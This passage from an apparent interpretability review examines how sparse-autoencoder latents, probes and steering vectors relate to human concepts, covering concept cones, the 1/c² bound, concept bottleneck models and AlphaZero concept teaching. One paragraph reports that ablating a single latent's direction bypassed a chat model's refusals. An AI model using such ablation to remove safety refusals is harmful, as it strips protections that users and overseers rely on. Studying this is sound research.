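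Larger dictionaries probably do worse on edits because their latents are narrower. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents, one latent was the best match for "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most were all tennis scenes, and one contained no visible ball. Tennis and balls occur together, so the latent matches the label well. If the editor removes the ball, the court and racket remain, so the latent is likely to stay on. Subtracting the untrained baseline doesn't correct for this, because the latent has learned a real pattern, but the wrong one.

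Splitting may also contribute. Suppose a large dictionary splits "striped breast" into ten latents for different kinds of bird. Three of these latents can cover the most common kinds and reach a decent F1, but an edited bird may activate one of the other seven. The edit may also produce a combination that was rare in training, such as stripes on a normally plain species, and a narrow latent might not respond to it.

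Karvonen and colleagues found a similar decline in language models. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so it learned gender along with profession. They set the latents most important for gender to zero and measured how much this improved the classifier on a balanced set. When they removed a fixed number of latents, most SAE designs did worse as the dictionary grew, while the Matryoshka design generally did better. Removing a concept requires finding nearly all the latents that carry it, so splitting and absorption interfere more with removal than with probing.

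### Labels that latents predict by correlation

A feature can predict a label without being part of how the network represents the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues give several examples. The best feature for identifying headlines from the Obama years responds to strings of numbers. A feature that separates human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82 mostly responds to full stops and other punctuation, because the AI texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often. Both would count as successes in a sparse-probing score.

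Other latents track the concept only under the conditions of the test. A latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the phrase at all.

Faulty labels can also make a good latent score poorly. One latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of 0.76 on a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe with 128 latents or a probe on the raw activations, both trained on the faulty labels.

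Some labels can be predicted even from an untrained network. Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on the full activations of Pythia-1B and of the same network with random weights. The probes were 94% accurate on the trained network and 84% accurate on the random one. A random network preserves a lot of information about which words are in the text, and those words are often enough to identify the topic or the language.

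SAEs have a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with part of each SAE fixed at, or held close to, its random starting values. Using a single latent on the SAEBench tasks, these restricted SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The researchers conclude that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a label by chance.

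The scores also depended on whether the encoder or the decoder was random. In SAEs with an L0 of 225, fixing the encoder at random values lowered the accuracy from 0.70 to 0.65, the same as raw activation values scored in SAEBench at that layer. Fixing the decoder at random values instead left the accuracy at 0.70, so the encoder had learned to detect the concepts even though its latents had random decoder directions.

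Those arbitrary directions are poorly suited to reconstructing a concept. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, and the SAEs had 73,728 latents. If 73,728 random directions are spread evenly, the closest one to a given concept direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it, which accounts for less than 1% of the concept's squared length. A single latent can therefore be among the best predictors of a concept even though its direction barely overlaps with the concept's direction.

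## Can a few native features rebuild the direction of a human concept?

The uncertainty principle is about building vectors, so its closest experimental counterpart is to write the direction of one human concept as a short weighted sum of native directions. Predicting a label from a few latents does not test the principle. The weights in the sum form one column of the translation matrix, so the fewer there are, the shorter the native description that the ks rule can guarantee for an input that combines several concepts.

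### Which vector stands for a concept?

A concept's readout direction, given by a probe's weights, can point far away from its pattern, which is what the concept adds to the activation vector. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* relates the two through a simple model:

x = αs + βd

Here s is the pattern, α is the amount of the concept, and β is the amount of an unrelated distractor d. A probe w reads α exactly if w · d = 0 and w · s = 1.

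Suppose s = (1, 0) and d = (0.8, 0.6). The probe is then w = (1, −1.33), and its cosine with s is 0.6. If a native feature coincides with s, that feature alone rebuilds the concept. But a researcher who used w as the concept's direction would find a best cosine of 0.6 and conclude from the 1/c² rule that at least three features are needed. At a cosine of 0.30, the median in one of Mehrafarin and Konstas's language models, the same mistake could raise the apparent minimum from one feature to twelve.

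The pattern can be recovered from the probe's readings z = w · x:

s = cov(x, z) / var(z)

This works because z equals α, so the covariance of x with z is var(α) times s, plus cov(α, β) times d. The second term is zero unless the concept and the distractor tend to occur together, as "happy" and "cat" did in the earlier example. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) compared classifier weights with patterns as concept directions in vision networks. The weights predicted concepts accurately but did not match the concepts' directions, and the patterns gave better estimates of a network's sensitivity to a concept.

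SAE atoms are patterns too, so comparing them with probe weights can make the human and native vocabularies look more dissimilar than they are.

### Concept cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compared the directions of concept bottleneck models with SAE atoms from the same layers. They used three vision networks (ResNet-50, ViT and DINOv2) and two collections of images: ImageNet, with 3,545 concepts, and bird photographs, with 168 attributes. For each concept direction v, they looked for weights αⱼ ≥ 0 that minimize

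‖v − Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ αⱼ

where the dⱼ are the SAE's atoms. The first term measures the error, and the second discourages the use of many atoms. The vectors that non-negative weights can produce form a cone, which gives the method its name.

Their main measures are:

- Coverage is the squared length of the rebuilt concept directions divided by that of the originals, summed over all concepts.
- R² measures how well a linear map from all the latent values predicts the CBM's concept scores.
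- Geometric alignment averages each atom's absolute correlation with the concept directions that match it best. Activation alignment does the same for their activity across images.

As a check, Rocchi and colleagues compared a trained TopK SAE with an untrained one whose directions were random. These are the results for DINOv2 on ImageNet:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.0098 | 0.868 |
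| R² | 0.767 | 0.267 |
| Average of the two alignments | 0.353 | 0.164 |

The random SAE predicts the concepts much worse but covers nearly 90 times as much of their directions. Its coverage is higher for all three networks and both collections. Rocchi and colleagues explain that training concentrates the atoms in a compact region, while random atoms spread out evenly and form a wider cone.

Even random atoms can achieve high coverage here, because the SAE had twice as many atoms (1,536) as dimensions (768). By Wendel's theorem, that many random directions have an even chance of reaching every vector in the space with non-negative weights. When they fail, they still capture about 98% of a typical vector's squared length. The penalty λ probably accounts for most of the gap between that and the measured coverage of 0.868. Coverage doesn't measure how many atoms a reconstruction uses, which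 may be hundreds, so high coverage is not evidence that a few native features can rebuild a concept's direction.

The trained SAE's coverage of 1% is harder to explain. In another test, trained DINOv2 SAEs on ImageNet covered 27% of random directions, so they seem to rebuild random directions better than human concepts, though the comparison is rough because the penalty affects short vectors more than long ones. One likely reason is that the CBM's directions are readout weights, which avoid distractors, while the SAE's atoms have to represent distractors too. The ban on negative weights may also contribute, since a readout direction often has to point away from other concepts. Either would explain how R² can be high while coverage is close to zero.

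The result is less extreme for ResNet-50 on the bird photographs. The trained SAE covered 25% of the concept directions and 10% of the directions from an untrained CBM. This SAE therefore rebuilds directions learned from the labels better than chance, although a random SAE still covered 65%.

Allowing more active latents per image raises coverage. The table shows SAEs with 3,072 atoms, trained on DINOv2 activations of ImageNet.

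| Active latents per image | Coverage | Geometric alignment | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.177 | 0.775 |
| 15 | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.802 |
| 37 | 0.526 | 0.078 | 0.806 |
| 74 | 0.838 | 0.074 | 0.802 |
| 307 | 0.923 | 0.074 | 0.801 |

Rocchi and colleagues see a trade-off in which denser codes recover more of the concept space, but individual atoms match individual concepts less closely. They recommend an intermediate sparsity. However, random atoms also have high coverage and low alignment, so the gain in coverage may only mean that the denser SAEs have more evenly spread atoms. R² hardly changes after the first row, which suggests that the latents of the denser SAEs contain little extra information about the concepts.

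Coverage also varied widely between SAE designs. On the bird photographs with DINOv2, it was 0.14 for the TopK SAE and 0.75 for both the standard SAE and the JumpReLU SAE, which gives its latents an activation threshold. R² was between 0.83 and 0.94 for all six designs tested.

### Steering vectors as sums of latents

Steering vectors are a fairer test. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. They usually compute it as a difference of means, so it is a pattern.

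In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) made such vectors for LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that also accepts images. For each of 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes, they subtracted the average activation for one class from the average for the other. Steering the model with these vectors had the intended effect. For example, when they gave it a picture of hay bales on a farm and steered it towards "pizza", it described a picnic.

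They then approximated each vector by a weighted sum of atoms from an SAE with about 32,000 latents, allowing negative weights. They optimized the weights directly instead of running the SAE's encoder. The objective rewarded a high cosine with the steering vector and penalized the number of nonzero weights. Cosine rose with the number of latents, and fewer than 100 were enough for a good approximation. Random vectors were much harder to approximate, and neurons made a worse dictionary than SAE latents. By comparison, the 100 closest of 32,768 random directions in 4096 dimensions would capture only about a quarter of an unrelated vector's squared length.

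Steering took even fewer latents, with approximations of about 20 latents working about as well as the full vectors. The latents with positive weights responded to images of the target class, and those with negative weights to images of the original class.

A human describes such a vector with two concepts, like "pizza" minus "hay". Its native description is 10 to 50 times as long but uses less than 1% of the dictionary. The averaging may explain much of this length. The SAE had only about five active latents per position, but different pictures of pizza can activate different latents, and the average includes them all. A concept's direction can therefore have a much longer native description than any single activation vector in the average.

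The SAE's training data also affects the length. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, studied the refusal direction, which is the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of a small Qwen model, one using web text and the other using chat conversations. For each SAE, they took the k latents whose average values differed most between harmful and harmless instructions and fitted new weights to rebuild the direction.

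One latent from the chat SAE rebuilt the refusal direction better than 32 latents from the web SAE. Removing that latent's direction from the model's activations also bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE to dedicate a latent to them. The most relevant latent in the web SAE responded more broadly to mentions of harm. The researchers trained only one SAE on each dataset, so the exact ratio may not hold for other seeds. But the network and the concept were the same in both cases, and the web SAE's native description was much longer because of its training data.

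### What can go wrong in such a decomposition

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows that feeding a steering vector to the SAE's encoder, the quickest way to decompose it, gives misleading answers. When the encoder was given a Gemma 2 2B steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, its strongest latent had a value of 95.0. When it was given a vector of zeros, the same latent had a value of 89.1, and most of the other top latents were also the same.

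The encoder's constant offsets cause this. Ordinary activation vectors share a large common component, which the offsets are meant to cancel. Subtracting one average from another to make a steering vector removes that component, so the offsets activate latents by themselves. Making the steering vector longer doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the missing component.

Negative weights are a separate problem, because an SAE sets them to zero. Among latents that were active on the prompts used to make the vector, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the desired behaviour, so they should have negative weights in the decomposition. When an SAE removes such a latent, a different one may become active in its place. Mayne and colleagues found one such replacement that rarely responded to either kind of prompt. It appeared in the decomposition because its direction had a cosine of −0.82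 with that of a latent that should have had a negative weight.

Neither problem affects the results of Rajaram and colleagues or Kissane and colleagues, who fitted the weights directly and allowed negative ones. But the fitted weights show only how to build the vector. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an atom can point in the right direction while its latent almost never activates, because the encoder determines which latents are active. So a short sum of atoms may not be a sum of features that the SAE would find in real inputs.

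Some of the features in a sum may also have no effect on the behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) relates a refusal direction to seven SAE features for styles of speech, such as hedging, politeness and apology. Only one of them, which produces the standard opening words of a refusal, accounted for the causal effect. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but strengthening it never made the model open with an apology. Rebuilding this direction takes several features, but one may be enough to predict the effect of an intervention.

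A human concept can also take many native features to describe because its one-word label covers several things. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired activations from unsafe responses with similar ones from safe responses and trained a small SAE on the differences. The overall "unsafe" direction contained components related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

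When the dictionary is trained on differences, the steering vectors resemble its training data, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. But the result is then weaker evidence about the network's own features, because a dictionary fitted to unsafe-minus-safe differences is likely to represent those differences with few atoms, much as adding "east" to the native dictionary let a single atom represent the eastward vector.

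### From cosines to minimum counts

Researchers often report only the cosine between a concept and its best-matching feature. The 1/c² rule converts that cosine into the minimum number of perpendicular features needed to rebuild the concept. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares persona vectors with the features of a crosscoder. Persona vectors are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, and a crosscoder is a relative of the SAE trained on two models at once. The highest cosine for any persona was 0.380, between the sycophancy vector and one feature. That feature accounts for 14% of the vector's squared length, and no other feature accounts for more, so rebuilding the vector would take at least seven features if they were perpendicular.

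This fits the finding that several features resemble each persona. The "evil" vector matches features for violence, manipulation and adversarial prompts. But these matches don't show how much of the vector the features rebuild together, so rebuilding it could take far more than seven features.

The rule also converts a number of features into a minimum for their largest cosine. If 100 perpendicular features rebuild a vector, at least one of them has a cosine of 0.1 or more with it. For 20 features, the minimum is 0.22. These cosines are small, but the best of 32,768 random directions in 4096 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.065. In the refusal experiment, one chat latent did at least as well as 32 web latents, so if the web latents were perpendicular, their typical cosine with the refusal direction was at most 18% of the chat latent's.

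| Direction | Reported result | What the rule implies for perpendicular features |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy persona | Best cosine 0.380 | At least 7 features |
| Image class, close approximation | Fewer than 100 latents | Best cosine at least about 0.1 |
| Refusal, web SAE | 32 latents no better than 1 chat latent | Typical cosine at most 18% of the chat latent's |

SAE features are not perpendicular, and overlapping features can break the rule. Rocchi and colleagues give an example with two features at equal angles on either side of a concept. If each angle is 60 degrees, each feature has a cosine of 0.5 with the concept, and adding the two in equal amounts rebuilds it exactly, whereas the rule would require four features.

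The rule can overestimate the number of features needed by an arbitrarily large factor. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs pairs of atoms whose cosine with the target is as small as one likes. If the cosine is 0.1, the two atoms point in nearly opposite directions. When each is given a weight of 5, the parts unrelated to the target cancel and the sum is exactly the target, so two features are enough where the rule predicts 100.

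The ratio R from the general form of the uncertainty principle corrects for this. Suppose n atoms rebuild a concept direction h of length one, with weights βⱼ. Taking the dot product of the sum with h gives

1 = Σⱼ βⱼ(h · fⱼ) ≤ c‖β‖₁ ≤ c√n ‖β‖₂

Since R is the squared length of h divided by the sum of the squared weights, ‖β‖₂ equals 1/√R, and therefore

**n ≥ R/c²**

In the example with weights of 5, R is 1/50, so the corrected minimum is 2, the number actually used. For the sycophancy vector, three features could be enough only if R were about 0.43 or less, which would mean the features partly cancelled. In the SAEs that Costa and Tolooshams measured, R averaged 1.2 to 1.3, so the original rule would have set the minimum slightly too low. But they measured ordinary activation vectors, and steering vectors may involve more cancellation because they have negative weights.

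Cosine similarity also treats every direction as equally important, although the network may ignore some of them. The 20 latents that were enough to steer LLaVA-NeXT matched the target direction less closely than the larger sets did, but they apparently contained most of what affected the output.

### A task with known concepts

In all these experiments, a human concept may require many native features because it was poorly chosen. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, reduced this risk by using a task whose mechanism earlier research had traced. GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and has to continue with "Mary". The circuit for this task uses three attributes: the name that occurs once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

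Makelov and colleagues used labelled sentences to compute a feature for each value of each attribute. For example, the feature for "the repeated name is John" is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. They rebuilt each activation by adding three features, one for each attribute, to the overall average. This supervised dictionary is a human concept dictionary with an L0 of three.

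It was also faithful in all three senses. The model could still do the task when the rebuilt activations replaced its own. To test interventions, Makelov and colleagues subtracted the feature for one name and added the feature for another. They checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it did with an activation from a real sentence containing the new name.

Makelov and colleagues tested SAEs on the same task with the same limit on edits. An algorithm chose up to two latents to remove or add, to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the real sentence. A two-latent edit could succeed trivially if one latent represented a whole combination of names and positions, because swapping it would overwrite all of them. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed.

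The results depended on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs with three active latents, trained on sentences from the task, came close to the supervised dictionary. So did gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from its value. Standard SAEs did much worse, and allowing them more latents helped only slightly. Edits were also much worse when the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, so the successful SAEs had learned useful directions.

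In this task, a few human concepts and a few latents can both describe and control the same activations. The uncertainty principle allows this because the two dictionaries are similar enough. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The sentences followed fixed templates, the attributes came from an existing analysis of the circuit, and the best SAEs were trained only on this task. Standard SAEs trained on general web text made even worse edits than those trained on the task.

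## How many human concepts does it take to describe one native feature?

The 1/c² rule also works in reverse, so if no direction in a set of perpendicular concept directions closely matches a feature, rebuilding the feature takes many of them. Researchers usually want a phrase describing which inputs activate the feature. This is easier because the phrase only has to predict when the feature is active, as a probe does for a concept.

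### Writing a description and scoring it

Peng and colleagues outline the basic procedure. A language model compares texts on which a latent has a high value with texts on which it has a low value, and proposes a concept that the first group shares. A language model then marks which texts in a sample contain that concept. The concept's score as a description of the latent is the agreement between these marks and the latent's values.

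A description's F1 score depends heavily on the share of test inputs that activate the latent. A balanced test inflates the scores of descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of inputs, and its description fits all of those and 5% of the rest. If half of the test inputs activate the latent, the description has an F1 of 0.98. But among 10,000 ordinary inputs, 100 activate the latent and the description fits 595, so F1 falls to 0.29.

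### Combining several concepts

Using more concepts can improve a poor description. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an image network trained to recognise scenes, using pictures in which people had labelled the pixels with 1,105 concepts. A neuron counted as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its value was highest. They scored each formula by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. Their search added one concept at a time and kept the ten best formulas at each step.

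The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per neuron to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of length ten, which described sports fields in general except football fields, raised this to 0.17. In a second network, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, scores were still rising at 30 concepts.

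Ten concepts describe a feature better than one does, but the match is still poor, since an IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.18. Part of the shortfall may come from the search, which can discard the beginning of the best formula at an early step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a method that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

A neuron with a long formula may still respond to related things. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. One of the meaningful neurons had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three contain vertical rails, so the formula would have had length one if the dataset had included a label for them.

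Formula length also differs from L0. A formula that joins ten concepts with OR describes the neuron over the whole dataset, but a particular image may contain only one of them. Exceptions also lengthen a formula. The latent for "mammal, except pigs" needs two concepts, and each further animal that gets its own latent in this way adds another "AND NOT".

### Concepts and features as sets of inputs

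*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a human concept as the set of inputs to which its label applies, and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. Describing a latent then means finding a human-concept set that matches the latent's set.

Proofs using convex hulls show when latents in a standard SAE, each active on one side of a flat boundary, can match a concept. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between any two points of the region. For a finite collection of inputs, a single latent can separate a concept's inputs from the others exactly when the hulls of the two groups do not touch. Several latents that must all be active can separate them exactly when the concept's hull contains none of the other inputs.

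Four inputs at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line show the difference:

- If the concept is {1, 2}, one latent that is active below 2.5 is enough.
- If it is {2, 3}, two latents are necessary, one active above 1.5 and the other below 3.5.
- If it is {1, 4}, no number of latents will do, because any latent that is active at both 1 and 4 is also active at 2 and 3.

These theorems assume that the boundaries can be placed freely, so they don't guarantee that training will find those boundaries. In one test on photographs, Zhang and colleagues raised the F1 for a species of fish from 0.45 with one latent to 0.77 by requiring five latents to be active together. The theorems don't apply to TopK SAEs, because a TopK latent also has to outrank other latents to be active, so the region where it is active can be irregular. For 12 of the 15 image and review concepts tested, a single TopK latent gave the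 best score.

The framework also explains why translating a concept into features and back can change it. To translate a concept C into features, we list every latent that is active on all inputs in C. To translate back, we collect every input that activates all the latents on the list. The result always contains C, because each input in C activates all of those latents, but it may also contain other inputs. If every latent that is active on all tigers is also active on all cars, "tiger" comes back as "tiger or car". The concept comes back unchanged only if each input outside it leaves at least one latent on the list inactive.

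So a latent can be a good detector for a concept while the concept is a bad description of the latent.

### What the latents for letters respond to

Zhang and colleagues measured this mismatch with a simple set of concepts, the first letters of words. They used the 168,964 tokens (words and word fragments) in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters. A probe on the full activations identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy, so the network clearly represents it. They examined all 26 letters in each of 36 SAEs, for a total of 936 SAE-letter pairs. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

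The strict definition above fails on real data because latents miss some inputs. Three latents active on 100%, 80% and 80% of a concept's inputs may be active together on only 60% of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched each letter to the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of its tokens.

Only 5% of the 936 matches were close, meaning that at least 70% of the latent's tokens also started with the letter. In another 55%, the latent covered the letter and no other, but included many extra tokens. These latents had a median recall of 0.97 and contained 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter did, so only about 36% of a typical latent's tokens started with the letter. In the remaining 40%, the latent covered another letter as well, or no suitable latent existed. Choosing the latent with the best F1 instead of the most specific one left the share of close matches at 5%.

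Most of these broad latents seem to mean roughly "this letter near the start". They were active on 25–90% of tokens with the letter in second place but not first, compared with 3–27% of tokens with it in neither place. The latent for B is also active on "getBean" and "listBox". But the obvious short descriptions fit badly. The typical F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55 to 0.65 for "starts with the letter", "has it among the first two letters", "has it among the first three", "contains it" and a rule written by a language model. The language model's rule for B had scored 0.93 on a balanced sample, which is the same effect as in the example with 10,000 inputs.

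A better description would need exceptions. The latent for B misses Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", and the one for M misses those that begin with "meN-". The network represents the first letter weakly in such words. A complete description in human terms would have to mention position, language and perhaps more, even though the human concept that led to each latent is very simple.

The number of letters in a description also depends on how many latents the SAE allows to be active. The table shows three TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents each. The latent for each letter is the one whose encoder direction best matches the letter's probe.

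| Active latents (L0) | Letters that the latent mostly covers | Share of its tokens that start with its own letter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3 | 80% |
| 160 | 1.0 | 42% |
| 640 | 8.9 | 16% |

At an L0 of 640, the typical latent is active on at least half of the tokens for about nine letters. At an L0 of 40, it is much purer, but it is usually active on less than half of the tokens for even its own letter, because other latents are active on some of those tokens instead.

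These other latents are not simply narrower versions of the first. In one SAE, another latent absorbed 306 test tokens on which the latent for S was inactive. The absorbing latent responded to "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens started with S. Of 7,067 absorbing latents across the SAEs, none had a majority of tokens that also activated the latent it replaced. The example of pigs dropping out of "mammal" therefore oversimplifies absorption, at least for spelling.

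SAE latents also rarely preserve the hierarchies among human concepts. Every token that starts with "tw" starts with T, but in one SAE the best latent for "tw" was the one for W. Zhang and colleagues compared 58,104 pairs in which one human concept contains another, and found properly nested latents for only 0.8%. In 39% of pairs, both concepts mapped to the same latent, and in 29% they mapped to two latents, neither of which contained the other. When the team translated 1,628 concepts into latents and back, 0.3% returned unchanged. For letters, the figure was 6%.

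### Short descriptions of randomly chosen latents

Letters are concepts that people chose, but Zhang and colleagues started from the latents. They drew 150 at random, showed a language model 30 tokens that activated each latent and 30 that did not, and prompted it to describe the latent in at most 20 words. The model produced a rule for 79% of the latents, but only 26% had a rule that passed a test on new tokens. Passing required an average accuracy of 75% on active and inactive tokens, where guessing gives 50%.

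The 26% success rate is low, but the experiment was poorly suited to many latents. It varied only one token after a fixed kind of prompt, so a latent that responds to the topic of a paragraph or the tone of a conversation would look meaningless. A rule written from 30 examples may also miss a pattern that a person could describe after seeing more. The result is therefore better evidence about short descriptions of isolated tokens than about SAE latents in general.

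Some combinations of latents were easier to describe than single ones. For 31% of 120 pairs of latents that were active together much more often than chance, a short rule fitted the tokens that activated both latents with an F1 above 0.7. Rules for the tokens that activated only one latent of a pair reached that score in 1–4% of cases. In one pair, one latent responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs for sorting and arranging, and the tokens they shared were verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete". So adding a second native feature can shorten the human description instead of adding another list of concepts to it. But these were selected pairs, and the language model could not describe a pattern in six of them.

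The translation works better when it starts from the latents. Of the rules written for latents, 46% led back to the same latent. Zhang and colleagues point out that the comparison between the two directions is uneven, since a language model can describe any set of tokens, whereas an SAE has only a fixed set of latents. When one latent's active tokens fell within those of a broader latent that was active on less than 1% of tokens, the broader latent usually represented a more general concept, as "news media" is for "CNN" and "Reuters".

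### Could a feature have no human description?

When a description of a feature fails, the feature may need a longer one, or no description may work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept alien if it matters to the network's computation but nobody can effectively translate it into concepts that people understand. They argue that interpretability research may be fundamentally limited if a network relies on many alien concepts.

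They call the opposite view explanatory optimism. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence, and the weak form holds that people can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They present explanatory optimism as a conjecture that the field depends on, and offer no argument that it is true.

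The strong form allows very long descriptions, because it gives people unlimited time, memory aids and other tools. A network could therefore have no alien concepts and still have features that take thousands of human concepts to describe. The uncertainty principle concerns only the length of descriptions, so it can't show whether alien concepts exist. The 74% of latents in the random sample that had no successful rule can't show this either, because a 20-word rule tests only short descriptions.

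Whether a feature looks strange also depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's reading of a well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He interprets it as a detector for a shape that the two have in common. On this interpretation, describing the neuron takes one shape concept rather than two object concepts.

### Adding a word to the human vocabulary

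The shape example suggests changing the vocabulary rather than lengthening the description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and propose new words for machine concepts that people lack. They concede that existing words might be enough to describe any concept, but consider long descriptions impractical. For example, it would be hard to talk about houseboats and courthouses if we had to define "house" at every mention.

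In Hewitt and colleagues' demonstration, a new word is an extra entry in a language model's vocabulary, with a vector learned from examples of preferred responses. The model's other weights stay the same. One such word controlled the length of responses, another made them more varied, and a third stood for the model's own concept of a good response. These words are easy to use in a prompt, but a person can use a word without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues also make this distinction, and they suggest choosing concepts just beyond what the learner already understands.

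A new word changes the uncertainty bound because it adds an atom to the human dictionary, as "east" did to the native dictionary in the two-dimensional example. Suppose the human and native dictionaries start as orthonormal bases in 4096 dimensions that are as dissimilar as possible. An exact description of one native feature then takes 4096 human concepts. Adding a word for that feature's direction reduces the number to one, but it also raises μ to 1, which makes the general bound trivial.

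The benefit is mostly limited to inputs on which the named feature is active. Suppose an input activates 80 perpendicular features and people have words for ten of them. If all 80 are equally strong, the ten named features account for 12.5% of the activation vector's squared length. If the named features are three times as strong as the others, they account for 56%. Covering every input would make descriptions short, but it would take a word for nearly every feature, so for a typical SAE readers would have to learn tens of thousands of words.

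A word for the feature above would still have a definition with 4096 terms, because the bound applies to any attempt to build the new direction from the old concepts. People can instead learn the word from examples, as children learn most words.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess can be used to test whether people can learn machine concepts from examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could still be accurately predicted from its activations, so AlphaZero's concepts overlap considerably with human ones.

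Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and humans don't. They searched its activations for directions that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from those it rejects. They kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that a weaker network trained on examples of it chose better moves in new examples. The concept also had to be novel, which they judged by whether directions from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than directions from human games. This novelty test is close to comparing how well two dictionaries, one from each set of games, describe the concept.

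Each surviving concept came with prototypes, which are chess positions paired with AlphaZero's solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved some of these positions unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions for the same concepts, and finally tried new positions. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) report that all four did better after studying the solutions, but describe the study as preliminary and small.

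The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this unusual kind of puzzle. They could solve more positions without having a name or definition for what they had learned, so their scores don't measure whether they could have explained it. The study is also limited as evidence for explanatory optimism because the teachability filter had already removed the concepts that a weaker network could not learn, which would probably have included any alien concepts in AlphaZero.

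## How well do models work when they must pass through a few human concepts?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes predictions using only its scores for a set of labelled human concepts, so it tests whether those concepts are enough for the task. If they leave out something the task requires, the model should make more mistakes than an unrestricted network.

### Training a bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to grading knee x-rays for arthritis and identifying bird species in photographs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two datasets and lists 10 concepts for the x-rays and 112 for the birds.

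Every CBM has one part that turns the input into concept scores and another that turns the scores into a decision. There are several ways to train them:

- In joint training, both parts learn at once. Training minimizes the error on the task plus λ times the error on the concepts, so a small λ lets the model give up some accuracy on the concepts to gain accuracy on the task.
- In sequential training, the first part learns the concept labels, and then the second part learns to decide from the first part's scores.
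- In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels and receives the first part's scores only when the model is in use.
- A post-hoc CBM adds both parts to a finished network, whose own weights usually stay fixed.

Koh and colleagues found that their bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on both tasks. With each of the first three methods, the models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong.

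A CBM computes concept scores from an activation vector, as a probe does, but never rebuilds the vector from them. Its accuracy therefore tests only whether the concepts can predict the right output, which requires much less information than rebuilding the vector would. Eight yes-or-no concepts can form 256 patterns, which is enough in principle to give each of 200 bird species its own. In practice a model needs more concepts, because human concepts were not designed as an efficient code.

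### Accuracy with five concepts per decision

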